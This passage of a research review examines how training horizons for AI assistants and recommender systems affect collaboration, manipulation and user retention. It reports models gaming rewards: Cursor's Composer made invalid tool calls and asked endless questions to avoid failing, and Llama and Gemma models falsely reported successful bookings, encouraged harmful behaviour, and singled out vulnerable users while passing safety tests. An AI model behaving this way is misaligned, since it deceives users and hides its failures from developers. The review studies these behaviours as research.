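The size of these gains may not carry over to current assistants, which are far stronger than an 8-billion-parameter model that solves 16.5% of its mathematics problems. A stronger model might need fewer questions or make better use of the answers.

The simulated users are a more serious limitation. For the writing task, the simulator's prompt contained the finished article the user supposedly wanted and an instruction to steer the chat back to that goal, so every question already had an answer. Real people often work out what they want only after seeing a draft, so *DiscoverLLM* (2026) builds simulated users who develop their intentions during the conversation.

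Simulated users are also easier to please than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 real people. The simulators made the tasks easier, which inflated the agents' success rates. They gave uniformly positive feedback where people expressed dissatisfaction.

A fixed goal also rules out preference shaping. The assistant could not persuade the simulated user to want an easier article, so the experiment can't show whether a horizon of a few turns would have rewarded it for doing so. Fixing the goal at the start can be a deliberate safeguard, but here it means that CollabLLM tests only the part of the argument that concerns collaboration.

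### Dividing a final reward among the turns

CollabLLM simulates several continuations of the conversation for every reply it scores. Another option is to run the conversation once, score the outcome, and estimate how much each turn contributed to it. *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a second language model to do this. The model gives each turn a score $\mathcal{R}^k$, and is trained so that the scores in a conversation add up to a good prediction of its outcome.

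The version that did best in most of their tests then divides the actual outcome reward $R$ among the $K$ turns:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{R}}^k = \frac{\exp(\mathcal{R}^k/\eta)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(\mathcal{R}^j/\eta)} \cdot R$$

The constant $\eta$ controls how unequal the shares are. When it is close to zero, a single turn gets almost everything, and when it is very large, all turns get equal shares. For instance, if a conversation earns 0.8 and its three turns have shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, they receive 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08.

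Wang and colleagues tested the method on a 3-billion-parameter model with simulated users. The table shows their results with one of the three learning algorithms they tried.

| Task and measure | Before training | Whole outcome reward credited to every turn | Outcome reward divided among turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics tutoring: accuracy (%) | 25.8 | 29.1 | 32.5 |
| Document writing: BLEU | 25.0 | 37.4 | 44.8 |
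| Medical advice: diagnosis score | 25.5 | 65.1 | 69.2 |

In the medical task, where the assistant has to draw out a patient's symptoms, a single reward at the end of the conversation accounted for most of the improvement. The experiment didn't include a comparison with one-turn training, so we can't tell how much of this came from the longer horizon and how much from training of any kind. But the results indicate that the outcome of one conversation contains enough information to teach the assistant useful early turns.

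The method also seems to divide credit sensibly among turns. In one tutoring conversation, the assistant's first turn, which cleared up an ambiguity, scored highest from training step 20 onwards. Three human experts picked the best and worst turns in 32 conversations, and the method's picks matched 48 of their 64 choices, compared with 16 expected by chance.

In the tutoring task, however, the simulated student holds the full problem and reveals it piece by piece, and the tutor succeeds if its final answer is correct. The reward doesn't depend on whether the student can solve the next problem alone. Real tutoring is mainly meant to teach students to do that, and much of their independent work happens after the session has ended.

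### Gains that arrive late in a task

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that training over a whole task doesn't improve every step. The researchers trained models on coding, tool use, database queries and a grid game, then varied how many turns the models had. They counted a task as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeded.

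With the full number of turns, a trained 4-billion-parameter model solved 59.0% of the coding tasks, and the original model solved 48.3%. With a quarter of the turns, the trained model did worse than the original, solving 29.2% against 34.0%. The same reversal occurred in the game.

To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put both models in identical situations and compared the quality of their next actions. The trained model did better in only 46.8% of the coding situations and 42.8% of those in the game. When the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand, it did better in about two thirds of both. It also overtook the original model as a task went on. Training had mainly taught the model to recover from errors and keep going. In coding, the average quality of its steps declined as its success over whole tasks rose.

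These gains still arrive inside the task, so a horizon that ends with the task captures them. But they don't fully fit the account in which a model plans well at the start and is rewarded later. An assistant trained this way may have learned to rely on having many turns, which would make it worse than one without this training for a user who gives up early.

Zhu and colleagues reduced this problem by randomly varying the turn limit during training, between 10% and 100% of the maximum, and telling the model how many turns it had left. When given a quarter of the turns, models trained this way had a success rate 7.5 percentage points higher on average than models trained the ordinary way, and they did no worse with all of the turns. None of these tasks involved people, so the results are more relevant to planning and persistence than to clarifying questions.

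### Learning about a user within one conversation

Much of the benefit of personalization can arrive within one conversation, even without memory from earlier sessions. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a task in which an assistant recommends one of eight exercise strategies. Each simulated user has 20 attributes, such as lifestyle and health conditions, and a fixed rule determines which strategy suits them. The assistant starts with no information about the user and gets the task's reward only if its recommendation at the end is right.

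A reward this late makes it hard to learn which early questions helped. Wan and colleagues therefore add a reward for curiosity at each turn. A separate model reads the conversation and estimates the probability $b_t(u^*)$ that the user belongs to their true type $u^*$. The assistant's extra reward is the improvement in this estimate:

$$r_t^{\text{int}} = \gamma\, b_{t+1}(u^*) - b_t(u^*)$$

With $\gamma = 1$, these rewards add up to the final estimate minus the first one, so asking again about something already clear adds no reward. Adding rewards of this form leaves the best policy unchanged, by an earlier theorem. Wan and colleagues hypothesize that it may make that policy easier to learn.

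The assistant chose the right strategy for 54% of users before reinforcement learning, 68.5% after training on the final reward alone, and 87.5% with the curiosity reward. In a second task, a teacher must adapt to a student who prefers either stories or hands-on activities. After three turns with the curiosity-trained teacher, a model reading the conversation could identify the student's preference more than 90% of the time, against about 70% with ordinary multi-turn training.

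These results support cutting the horizon at the end of the session, because learning about the user raised the reward before the conversation ended. But the users were simulated and had fixed traits, and an assistant might learn less in one session about someone whose needs emerge over months.

Some versions of the curiosity reward went wrong. One rewarded the assistant when the separate model became more certain about the student, whether or not it was right. The assistant, acting as a teacher, then insisted on hands-on activities with a student who had asked for stories, which made the conversation look like one with a hands-on student. Wan and colleagues call this controlling behaviour. The assistant overrode the student's preferences, which were fixed, to earn reward within a single conversation. Rewarding accuracy about the student's true type solved the problem, but this requires knowing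 the true type during training.

### When a question is a way to avoid failing

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model Composer on real users to avoid the errors of a simulator. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process. Cursor releases a version of the model, records how users respond to it, and converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. It then updates the model, checks the new version for regressions on a set of tests, and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

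Most interactions are short, so feedback arrives within an hour of the model suggesting an edit. In an A/B test, which compares versions given to different users, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. These gains are small, but unlike the simulated results above, they come from people doing their own work.

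The training also gave Composer a way to avoid failure. Composer has to call tools in a set format to edit files or run commands, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. Because a discarded example could not lower its reward, the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

The other way looked like good collaboration. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of the reward came from its edits and code it never wrote could not count against it. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made it better to stop asking and start editing. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the share of responses with edits had begun to fall steeply, and changed the reward.

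A longer horizon would not have fixed this. Suppose an edit earns +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if they reject it, and a question earns 0. On a hard request, the user has a 30% chance of keeping an immediate edit and a 40% chance of keeping one made after they answer a question. Editing immediately then earns −0.4 on average, asking before editing earns −0.2, and asking questions until the user gives up earns 0. Asking until the user gives up therefore has the highest return, however many turns are included. If an abandoned task earned −1, asking before editing would be the best choice.

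A horizon that covers the whole task is therefore useful only if the reward includes the task's outcome. CollabLLM extracted a final solution from the conversation and scored it, so a conversation containing only questions could receive no reward for the task. It also applied a penalty for how much the user had to read and type. *Ask or Answer* illustrates why such a penalty helps. When questions carried no penalty, its assistant asked too many, conversations averaged 5.83 turns, and their quality collapsed. A moderate penalty per question shortened conversations to about three turns, with results close to the best.

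It also means that an increase in clarifying questions is poor evidence that training has made an assistant more collaborative. According to the argument for the cut, good collaboration should increase reward inside the task. Composer's questions did increase its reward, but users got less of their code written.

Jackson and colleagues expect rewards to become less frequent as coding agents take on longer jobs and users check in only every few hours. But they expect each reward to reflect the user's view of a complete outcome rather than of a single edit.

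## Does preference shaping pay only across sessions?

Shaping a user's preferences can raise reward within a single session. The argument for the cut also assumes that it lowers reward at first and raises it only in later sessions, which is not always true. In one set of experiments, language models learned to deceive and flatter simulated users to get ratings that arrived within two turns. Studies of real people suggest that some effects of an assistant appear in the first conversation and others build up over days or weeks, but none of these studies trained a model to produce those effects.

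### Time to change, time to reward and time to harm

Influence can be slow in three different ways:

- The time to change is how long it takes for the user to want, believe or approve of something different.
- The time to reward is the payback time of the influence, or how long it takes for its gains in reward to exceed its cost.
- The time to harm is how long it takes for the user to end up worse off.

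The argument for the cut depends only on the reward arriving late. Suppose a user asks whether a mole needs to be seen by a doctor, and the assistant wrongly reassures them. The user's belief changes within a minute and they immediately give a good rating, but the harm may take a year to appear. A cut at the end of the session therefore doesn't discourage the reassurance.

An assistant can also change a user's preferences in one session and be rewarded for it only in later ones. Suppose it spends an evening persuading a user that thorough reports are a waste of time. The user gives in but is annoyed and rates the session badly, then gives good ratings to short, easy reports in later weeks. Cutting the horizon at the end of the session works here, even though the user changed quickly, because the later ratings no longer reward the persuasion. So evidence that people change fast, or that they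 suffer later, isn't enough to tell whether a cut would help.

### Flattery that pays the same evening

In the earlier numerical example, shaping produced no net gain in reward until the fifth session. Suppose instead that a user brings a weak business plan, and the assistant praises it rather than looking for its flaws. The user gets less useful work done, which lowers the reward during the session by 3 points, but leaves delighted and gives a closing rating 4 points higher. The flattery has therefore raised total reward by 1 point by the end of the session.

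Afterwards, the user might forget about it, grow fond of the assistant and rate each later session 1 point higher, or discover the flaws and rate each later session 1 point lower.

| Training horizon | No later effect | Later sessions gain 1 each | Later sessions lose 1 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One turn | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| One session | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Two sessions | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| Five sessions | +1 | +5 | −3 |

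Cutting the horizon after one session does not remove the incentive to shape preferences. If the user grows fond of the assistant, the cut reduces the incentive from 5 points to 1. If the user becomes disillusioned, as with clickbait, the cut keeps an incentive that a five-session horizon would have removed.

A one-turn horizon discourages the flattery here, along with clarifying questions, but only because the good rating comes later than the flattery. If the user gives a thumbs-up to the flattering reply itself, one-turn training rewards the flattery too. The developer would then have to change the reward instead of the horizon, for example by having someone check the business plan.

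### Training on simulated thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that training can find incentives like this. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training, and repeated the following steps until the reward stopped rising:

1. The model talks to simulated users, each with their own background and opening message.
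2. Another language model takes the user's point of view and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The program averages the ratings in each conversation. It treats the top sixteenth of conversations as having received a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as having received a thumbs-down.
4. A learning algorithm makes replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second group less likely.

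They used four kinds of conversation:

| Setting | Length in turns | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat with users tempted by drink, gambling, theft or violence | 1 | Encourage the behaviour |
| Booking a flight, hotel, restaurant or event with a tool that always fails | 2 | Report a successful booking, or put the user off booking |
| Advice to users unsure whether to try something harmful | 2 | Leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
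| Political questions | 1 | Agree strongly with the user, however extreme their view |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. The same happened with Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

The reward never covered more than two turns. In the one-turn settings, the model learned from the rating of a single reply. In the two-turn settings, the conversation's average rating determined the label for both replies, so a reply's label could depend on the next turn but on nothing later. Cutting the horizon at the end of each session would have changed nothing, because every conversation was already shorter than a session.

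One of the starting conversations shows that a harmful response can earn a high reward. A user wants three tickets to *Hamilton* for their parents' anniversary, and the search tool returns a database error that the user can't see. The user tends to rate the assistant badly if it mentions an error and well if it says the tickets are booked, though the family later finds out they aren't. Even extending the horizon to the end of the task might not help, because the user immediately believes the false claim.

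### Was this preference shaping?

Williams and colleagues call the behavior they observed "feedback gaming", which means getting good ratings in harmful ways. They avoid the stronger term "feedback tampering" because it suggests deeper and more lasting changes to a person's values. In the therapy setting, the users already wanted approval for gambling or drinking, and the model learned to provide it, which is harmful but didn't require changing what they wanted.

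The two-turn settings are closer to preference shaping. A false confirmation gives the user a false belief, and the user rates the assistant based on that belief. In the advice setting, users began undecided, and the model's omissions made them more likely to try the harmful thing. Those who did had a good experience and gave higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. This is a small version of the process that the cut is supposed to prevent, and it raises the model's ratings within two turns.

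The researchers designed the experiment so that harmful influence could earn an immediate reward. They acknowledge that it is unrealistic for harmful actions to lead so reliably to better ratings, and for a booking tool to fail every time. The experiment shows that harmful influence can be rewarded immediately, and that ordinary training will produce it when it is. It doesn't measure how often this happens with real users, and it includes no case of someone's lasting values changing.

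It also can't show whether a longer horizon would have made things worse. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. But they attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for longer horizons improve.

### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

Most people would probably not reward a therapist for recommending theft, so Williams and colleagues split the simulated users in the therapy setting into a group that gave good ratings to harmful encouragement and a group that didn't. The users' background notes described the first group as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the second as independent. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while treating the others properly.

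This is a problem for any cut based on the average time preference shaping takes to make up for its initial loss of reward. Suppose flattery loses 3 points with 98% of users and gains 1 point with the other 2%. An assistant that flatters everyone loses 2.92 points per user on average, but one that can recognize the 2% and flatter only them gains 0.02 points per user. Training would then discourage flattering everyone but could still encourage selective flattery. The cut therefore depends on how long shaping takes to make up its loss with the most susceptible users the model can identify.

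The model didn't need a note about gullibility to identify vulnerable users. In one variant, the only difference between the groups was that the vulnerable users' favourite colour was red and the others' was blue, and the model learned to use that. In another, both groups began with identical messages, so the model had to distinguish them by what they wrote next. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Half the users were vulnerable in both variants, so they are an easier test than the 2% case.

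### Safeguards that changed the form of the influence

Shortening the horizon would not have helped, so the safeguards had to change the training data. Williams and colleagues first mixed in standard examples of safe and unsafe answers. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, but they improved the model's scores on safety tests. That could mislead a developer into thinking the problem was gone.

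The researchers then used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version they tried worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the overtly harmful conversations, but the model being trained still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The model then learned to talk users out of wanting to book, for example by asking whether they were sure about New York in such weather. This influence on what users want is closer to preference shaping and harder to detect than the lie, which users would eventually have discovered.

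Standard tests for flattery and toxic language were also poor at detecting the problem. The harmful models often scored almost the same as the original, and the therapy model trained with 2% vulnerable users showed no difference.

### Ratings from real users

Later work with real users supports part of this result. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model using heart-shaped "Love" reactions from people chatting with Meta's assistant. Only about 0.1% of replies received one, so the researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would, and used its predictions as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

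In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, a moderate weight on the predicted reactions raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7%, and a heavier weight by 28%. The most visible change was a more positive and bubbly tone. Helpfulness scores fell as the weight increased, and safety scores fell at both weights. Too much training on the reaction could also produce repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often use it to end a chat warmly.

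The predicted reaction was to a single reply, so the assistant could benefit from being more affectionate within one session. However, Han and colleagues chose this signal partly because users who gave more Love reactions on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week, so a reward for one reply can still carry some information about retention. Their experiment shows that real people quickly reward a more affectionate tone, but they didn't measure whether the tone changed what those people wanted.

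Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for more serious influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They flagged conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that weren't their own, or act against their values. The most common severe risk, that of forming false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

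In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. In the wider analysis, some users sent personal messages the assistant had written and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". So approval can come before regret, as in the simulated experiments. But the link between risk and thumbs-up is a correlation among users who chose to give feedback, and a conversation that risks distorting someone's beliefs may not do so.

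Replacing users with a reward model might not solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model built to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes scored the riskier reply higher.

### One supportive conversation, then a month of them

Experiments that follow people over time can show how quickly those people change. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall an emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned each person to a five-minute text chat with one or the other. The analysis included 944 people from two such experiments, one with GPT-4o and one with Claude Opus 4.6.

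After the chat, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human stranger. Most of this gap seems to come from a change in the second group. By the paper's counts, the share who preferred an AI fell from about 62% before the chat in that group, but hardly moved from about 68% in the AI group.

The AI conversations changed people's beliefs. After five minutes, participants rated the AI's emotional support 0.91 standard deviations higher than they had expected to, whichever partner they had wanted. (By a common rule of thumb, 0.8 is a large effect.) Participants also rated the conversations well immediately. Even those who had wanted a human were about half a point more satisfied with the AI than others were with a stranger. A reward based on satisfaction would therefore have captured the conversation's success without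 waiting for the user to return. But the experiment compared an AI with a human, whereas training selects among different ways for an AI to behave.

In a follow-up with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. At the start and the end, participants said whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal matters with, and whether they would choose a person. They could choose both.

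| Assigned topics | Would choose an AI | Would choose a person |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Across all participants, the share choosing an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9% and the share choosing a person fell from 82.1% to 76.5%, both small effects of 0.12 standard deviations. Participants were surveyed only at the start and end of the month, so we can't tell whether the preference changed in the first few days or gradually.

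A rating at the end of each session would not measure this preference directly, but it might still reward behaviour associated with it. People whose assistant validated their feelings more often were more likely to prefer an AI at the end of the study, with the odds nearly doubling for each standard deviation of extra validation, after accounting for their initial preference. This correlation may not be causal, since people who were warming to the assistant may also have drawn more validation from it.

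### Three weeks of flattery

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) varied the assistant's behaviour directly, which makes their work more useful for judging what training would reward. They followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Three groups discussed personal problems in 12 sessions, one with an assistant that agreed with them, one with an assistant that stayed neutral and one with an assistant that challenged them. A fourth group had no sessions.

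People normally prefer advice from friends and family to advice from an AI. With the flattering assistant, this preference was 0.37 points (0.19 standard deviations) smaller on a seven-point scale than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted through all three weeks.

After each session, people also rated the flattering assistant's conversations as more helpful and reported feeling better, and neither rating rose over the three weeks. A reward based on either rating would therefore have favoured flattery within a single session, with no initial loss for later sessions to make up. In another of their experiments, 500 people tried all three assistants for three turns each, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance.

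Users' feeling of being understood, by contrast, increased over the weeks, and it increased faster with the flattering assistant than with the neutral one, even though neither assistant kept any memory between sessions. If developers rewarded this feeling, a horizon of several weeks could credit early flattery with some of the later increase. Ending the horizon at each session would remove that extra credit, but flattery would still receive more reward than neutral replies from the first session onwards.

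By the end, people in the flattering group were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than those in the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they didn't spend less time with others. A user's rating of the assistant after a session would not reveal this harm.

### Five days of personal advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) suggests that even if people warm to an assistant over time, a long horizon may not reward the assistant for making them do so. The researchers asked 992 people to talk with an AI about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the AI remembered earlier conversations, another had information from a survey, and a third wasn't personalized.

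Closeness to the AI rose by about 0.15 points per session and perceived usefulness by about 0.14, so both were roughly 0.6 points higher by the fifth day. The increases were similar in all three versions. Training favours a behaviour only if it gets more reward than the alternatives. If every version becomes more popular at the same rate, a longer horizon adds the same reward to each. There was also no group without an AI, so some of the increase could have come from taking part in a study and answering the same questions each day.

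After the first session, people were less willing to follow advice from the personalized versions, by 0.34 points for the one with memory and 0.39 for the one with survey information. The gap for the survey version narrowed by about 0.05 points per session. At that rate, the survey version would catch up in about the ninth session and need more sessions after that to make up for its earlier, lower scores.

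This fits the pattern that the argument for a session cut relies on, in which preference shaping brings a loss first and a possible gain much later. But the behaviour was tailoring advice to the user, which is usually considered good collaboration. If the assistant were rewarded for advice uptake, a session cut would discourage this tailoring along with any manipulation that had the same early loss and later gain.

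### Right answers now, worse judgment later

In the remaining experiment, reported in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged some items alone, discussed them with an AI that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items without help.

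The discussions immediately raised accuracy on the discussed items by about 21 percentage points on average, and people who had started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations. A reward for correct answers at the end of the discussion would have captured both effects.

It would have missed the decline on the new items. By week four, accuracy on those was 15.3 points lower than in the first session, almost entirely because people had become worse at recognizing fakes. Some of this may have been tiredness or short-term reliance on the AI, because accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which was not statistically significant. The study also had no group that practised without an AI, so it can't establish that the AI caused the decline.

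Here both the change and the reward came within a few minutes, while any harm took weeks to appear. A longer horizon could help people's independent judgment only if the reward included how well they judged news on their own, not just their accuracy with the assistant.

### What the human studies leave unknown

In all four of these projects, researchers chose how each assistant would behave and measured the effects on people. None trained a model to shape preferences. To know whether training creates an incentive to do so, we would also need to know which behaviours a model would discover, how much reward it would lose at first with each, and how users would rate it once their preferences had changed. A person who comes to prefer an AI for personal conversations may rate it more generously, or may expect more from it and rate it more harshly.

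The studies also can't rule out slow manipulation. Flattery is natural to test because people tend to like it straight away. Researchers would find it hard to think of a strategy that looks unhelpful for a week and starts working in the second month, and a trial lasting five days or four weeks would probably miss it.

A direct test would train copies of the same model on the same kind of returning users, some with a horizon of one session and others with a horizon of many. It would then compare changes in those users' preferences with changes in the preferences of people who had no assistant. This is difficult. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, point out that private companies hold most long-term conversation data, and that simulated users become unrealistic over long periods. They also regard persuasion spread over many sessions as harder to detect than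 persuasion within one. Williams and colleagues add that repeatedly deploying a model that may learn to manipulate real users would be expensive and ethically doubtful.

### Which influence does a session cut remove?

Ending the horizon at the session can remove the incentive for influence that takes several sessions to increase reward, such as lowering a user's standards in a way that annoys them for several sessions before it makes them easier to please. It can also remove the extra reward for flattery that makes users more generous in later sessions. It is reasonable to guard against both, especially as assistants begin to remember their users.

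The cut leaves in place the incentive for influence that is rewarded before the user leaves, including flattery, false reports of success and persuasion that improves the closing rating. Williams and colleagues saw models learn these kinds of influence, and ratings from real people provide some supporting evidence. The case for the cut is therefore strongest for a form of manipulation that researchers have not yet observed in these experiments. To address the forms they have observed, developers need a reward that a pleased but misled user can't raise, wherever the horizon ends.

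## What happened when recommenders and chatbots were trained to bring users back?

Recommender systems choose which videos, posts or products a person sees. Researchers have tried to train them on return visits since at least 2019, and the results show what can happen when the training horizon extends past the session. In live tests, users came back slightly more often. The tests tracked users' behavior but didn't measure whether the system had changed what they wanted. The evidence that longer horizons reward such changes comes from simulations.

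### Why YouTube tried a longer horizon

According to *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2019), most recommenders then in use estimated immediate engagement, such as clicks, and ignored how recommendations affect users later. This favours clickbait, whose drawbacks appear only later. Carroll and colleagues (2024), citing a 2019 talk by Minmin Chen, say that YouTube successfully tested a longer horizon as a remedy.

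*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a YouTube recommender whose reward adds up a user's activity over 4 to 10 hours, long enough to include a second visit the same day but not one the following week. Training the system to choose a good set of videos, rather than a single best one, raised the time people spent watching by 0.85%. But both versions in each live test used the same reward, so the results don't isolate the effect of the longer horizon. Watch time also doesn't measure whether people felt misled.

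According to Wu and Chang (2024), YouTube has since deployed a system that uses short-term predictions about each video to optimize long-term satisfaction directly.

### How a return visit becomes a reward

Zou, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, proposed FeedRec, a recommender for an online shop's endless product feed. Its reward at each step is a weighted sum of three terms:

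$$r_t = \omega_c\, m_t^c + \omega_d\, m_t^d + \omega_r\, \frac{\beta}{v^r}$$

Here $m_t^c$ counts clicks, $m_t^d$ measures how far the user scrolls, and $v^r$ is the time between two visits. The constant $\beta$ sets the scale of the return-time term, and each $\omega$ is a weight.

The term divides by the time between visits, so it gives most of its reward for getting frequent users to return even more often. With $\beta = 1$ and time in days, a return after one day earns 1, after two days 0.5, after five days 0.2 and after ten days 0.1. Shortening the gap from two days to one therefore adds 0.5, while shortening it from ten days to five adds only 0.1.

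Zou and colleagues tested FeedRec on 17 days of records from a shopping platform, where users returned after 5.2 days on average. They estimated its results without deploying it, by giving more weight to visits in which the existing system happened to make the choices FeedRec would have made. By these estimates, a version trained only on return time got more clicks per session than a version trained only on clicks (3.7 versus 2.6), and its users came back sooner (after 3.9 days versus 7.0).

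The version trained on returns thus got more clicks than the version trained on clicks, which suggests that a longer-term reward need not make the current session worse. But the estimates are rough. For one rival method, the estimated average gap between visits was 18.3 days, longer than the longest gap in the data, which was 17 days. The estimates are more useful for ranking the methods than for predicting when people would return.

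### Why credit is hard to assign over days

Suppose someone watches sixty videos on Monday evening and opens the app again on Wednesday. They may have come back because of one of the videos, a notification, a dull train journey or a football match. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), a paper from the image-sharing site Pinterest, describes the same difficulty in working out why people return to images they have saved. They may return days or weeks later, and content quality, site design and changes in what they want can all affect whether they do.

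A single recommendation also has a small effect compared with this noise. A standard statistical test needs about 160,000 users in each group to tell a return rate of 50.5% from one of 50%. Developers can run such a test for a new version of a recommender, but not for each of the millions of items it might show.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, trained on return times despite these difficulties. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, describe a system that sets eight weights, which determine how much predictions such as watch time, likes and follows count when the app ranks videos. After each session, the system receives the time $T(s_i)$ that passed before the user opened the app again. Training minimizes the discounted sum of these gaps:

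$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{i-1}\, T(s_i)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ applies only between sessions, so a recommendation early in a session gets as much credit for the user's return as one at the end. With $\gamma = 0$, only the gap between the current session and the next counts. Even then, the horizon extends past the end of the session, because the gap is known only when the next session starts.

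Cai and colleagues made several changes to get usable credit from this signal:

- Outside events affect when people return, so the system divides the actual gap by a predicted one.
- Very active users return quickly whatever they see, so the system trains separate policies for more active and less active users.
- Return times arrive hours or days late, when the policy has already changed, so training gives less weight to examples that no longer match the current policy.
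- Return times are rare compared with other feedback, so the system also gets immediate rewards for watch time, likes and comments.

### What Kuaishou gained

Cai and colleagues compared two values of $\gamma$ in a simpler version of the system, using a simulator built from real viewing records. Raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.9 shortened the average gap between visits by about an hour, from 2.00 to 1.96 days, and increased the share of users who came back the next day from 59.6% to 60.1%. Most results in this area mix a change of horizon with other changes, but this comparison isolates the effect of counting later sessions, which was small.

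The live test compared the full system with an automated search for good ranking weights. After about 100 days, people using the full system opened the app 0.45% more often, and the number of daily users was 0.2% higher. Next-day retention was 0.053% higher and seven-day retention 0.063% higher. Cai and colleagues consider these gains large for a short-video platform, where even a 0.01% improvement in retention is statistically significant. Retention rose slowly for the first 80 days and then sharply, so a month-long test would have missed much of the gain. But the two systems differed in their learning methods as well as their rewards, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the longer horizon.

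### Rewarding what predicts a return

Pinterest looked for behaviour within a session that predicts return visits, so that it didn't have to wait for the visits themselves. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) started with people who had used the site on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them became regular users, active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers trained a model to predict from a single day's behaviour who would become a regular user. Given one person who did and one who didn't, the model ranked the one who did higher 65–70% of the time.

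Saving images and exploring a subject in depth predicted regular use. Clicking on many things did not, once the researchers took account of how much each person normally clicked relative to what the site showed them. They turned these findings into three rewards and tested each on Pinterest's home page:

| Change to the reward | Sessions with a meaningful action, such as a save or search | Other results |
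|---|---|---|
| Credit an image for downloads and screenshots later in the session | +0.36% | Time in the app +0.10% |
| Penalize images that users open and leave almost at once | +0.16% | Time in the app +0.35% |
| Give extra weight to engagement with new interests | +0.10% | Weekly users with two or more kinds of interest +0.18% |

Pinterest's penalty is the clearest evidence from a live product that taking later visits into account can correct something like clickbait. After Pinterest introduced it, sessions without a meaningful action fell by 0.40%, and users hid and reported fewer images. The first version penalized any image that users left within one second. Total engagement on the home page improved, but over a longer period retention among less active users got worse. Pinterest fixed this by lowering the limit to half a second for those users.

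The reward for new interests is closer to preference shaping. Pinterest added it because retention depends partly on people finding new uses for the site. A person who came for recipes and now also saves garden designs may have found something they always liked, or the recommendations may have created the interest. Either could be good for the user. The test shows that people engaged with a wider range of subjects, but not which of these happened.

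### Chai's chatbots and day-30 retention

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reported much larger effects from a chatbot experiment on Chai's app, where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. A 6-billion-parameter language model wrote four possible replies to each message, a small reward model scored them, and the app sent the user the highest-scoring one. The researchers didn't train the chatbot itself by reinforcement learning, but this selection similarly favours replies that the reward model scores highly.

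One experiment compared versions of a chatbot that used three different reward models with a version that used none. Each reward model was trained to predict a short-run event. Each version of the chatbot had its own group of new users for 30 days.

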